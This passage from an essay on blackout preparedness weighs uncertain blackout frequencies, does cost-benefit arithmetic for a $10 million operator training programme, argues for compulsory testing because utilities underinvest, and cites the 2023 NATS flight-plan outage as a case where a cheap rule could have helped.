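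The historical record is too short to show which is right. Europe has had one blackout as severe as the Iberian one in 20 years. At 95 percent confidence, that is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 800 years to one every four years. This rate is for the whole continent, so the chance for any one country should be lower. A manager who wants to cut the budget can therefore choose a low probability, and nobody can prove it wrong.

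The objection therefore has some merit. If a blackout on this scale strikes a given grid once in 200 years, the $10 million programme would have to prevent half of a $4 billion loss to be worth its cost. But the calculation leaves out smaller emergencies, which are more common and need many of the same skills, and the chance of preventing a blackout altogether. If training gave operators a one in ten chance of preventing the blackout, f would be 10 percent before counting any faster recovery.

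A utility also has less reason to prepare than society does, because its customers bear most of the loss. If the utility bears 5 percent, preparation that prevents a tenth of a $4 billion loss saves it $20 million per blackout. The $10 million programme then pays for itself only if there is a blackout at least every two years. Regulators therefore have good reason to make the panel's recommended tests compulsory, since a utility following its own financial interest will tend to cut them.

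Some preparation costs almost nothing. When NATS's flight-plan software stopped in 2023, engineers waited about four hours before phoning the manufacturer. Automatic processing resumed an hour and 48 minutes after the call. If a rule had required them to phone within an hour, processing might have resumed at about 11:20, more than an hour before the stored flight data ran out. A one-day drill could have shown the need for such a rule.
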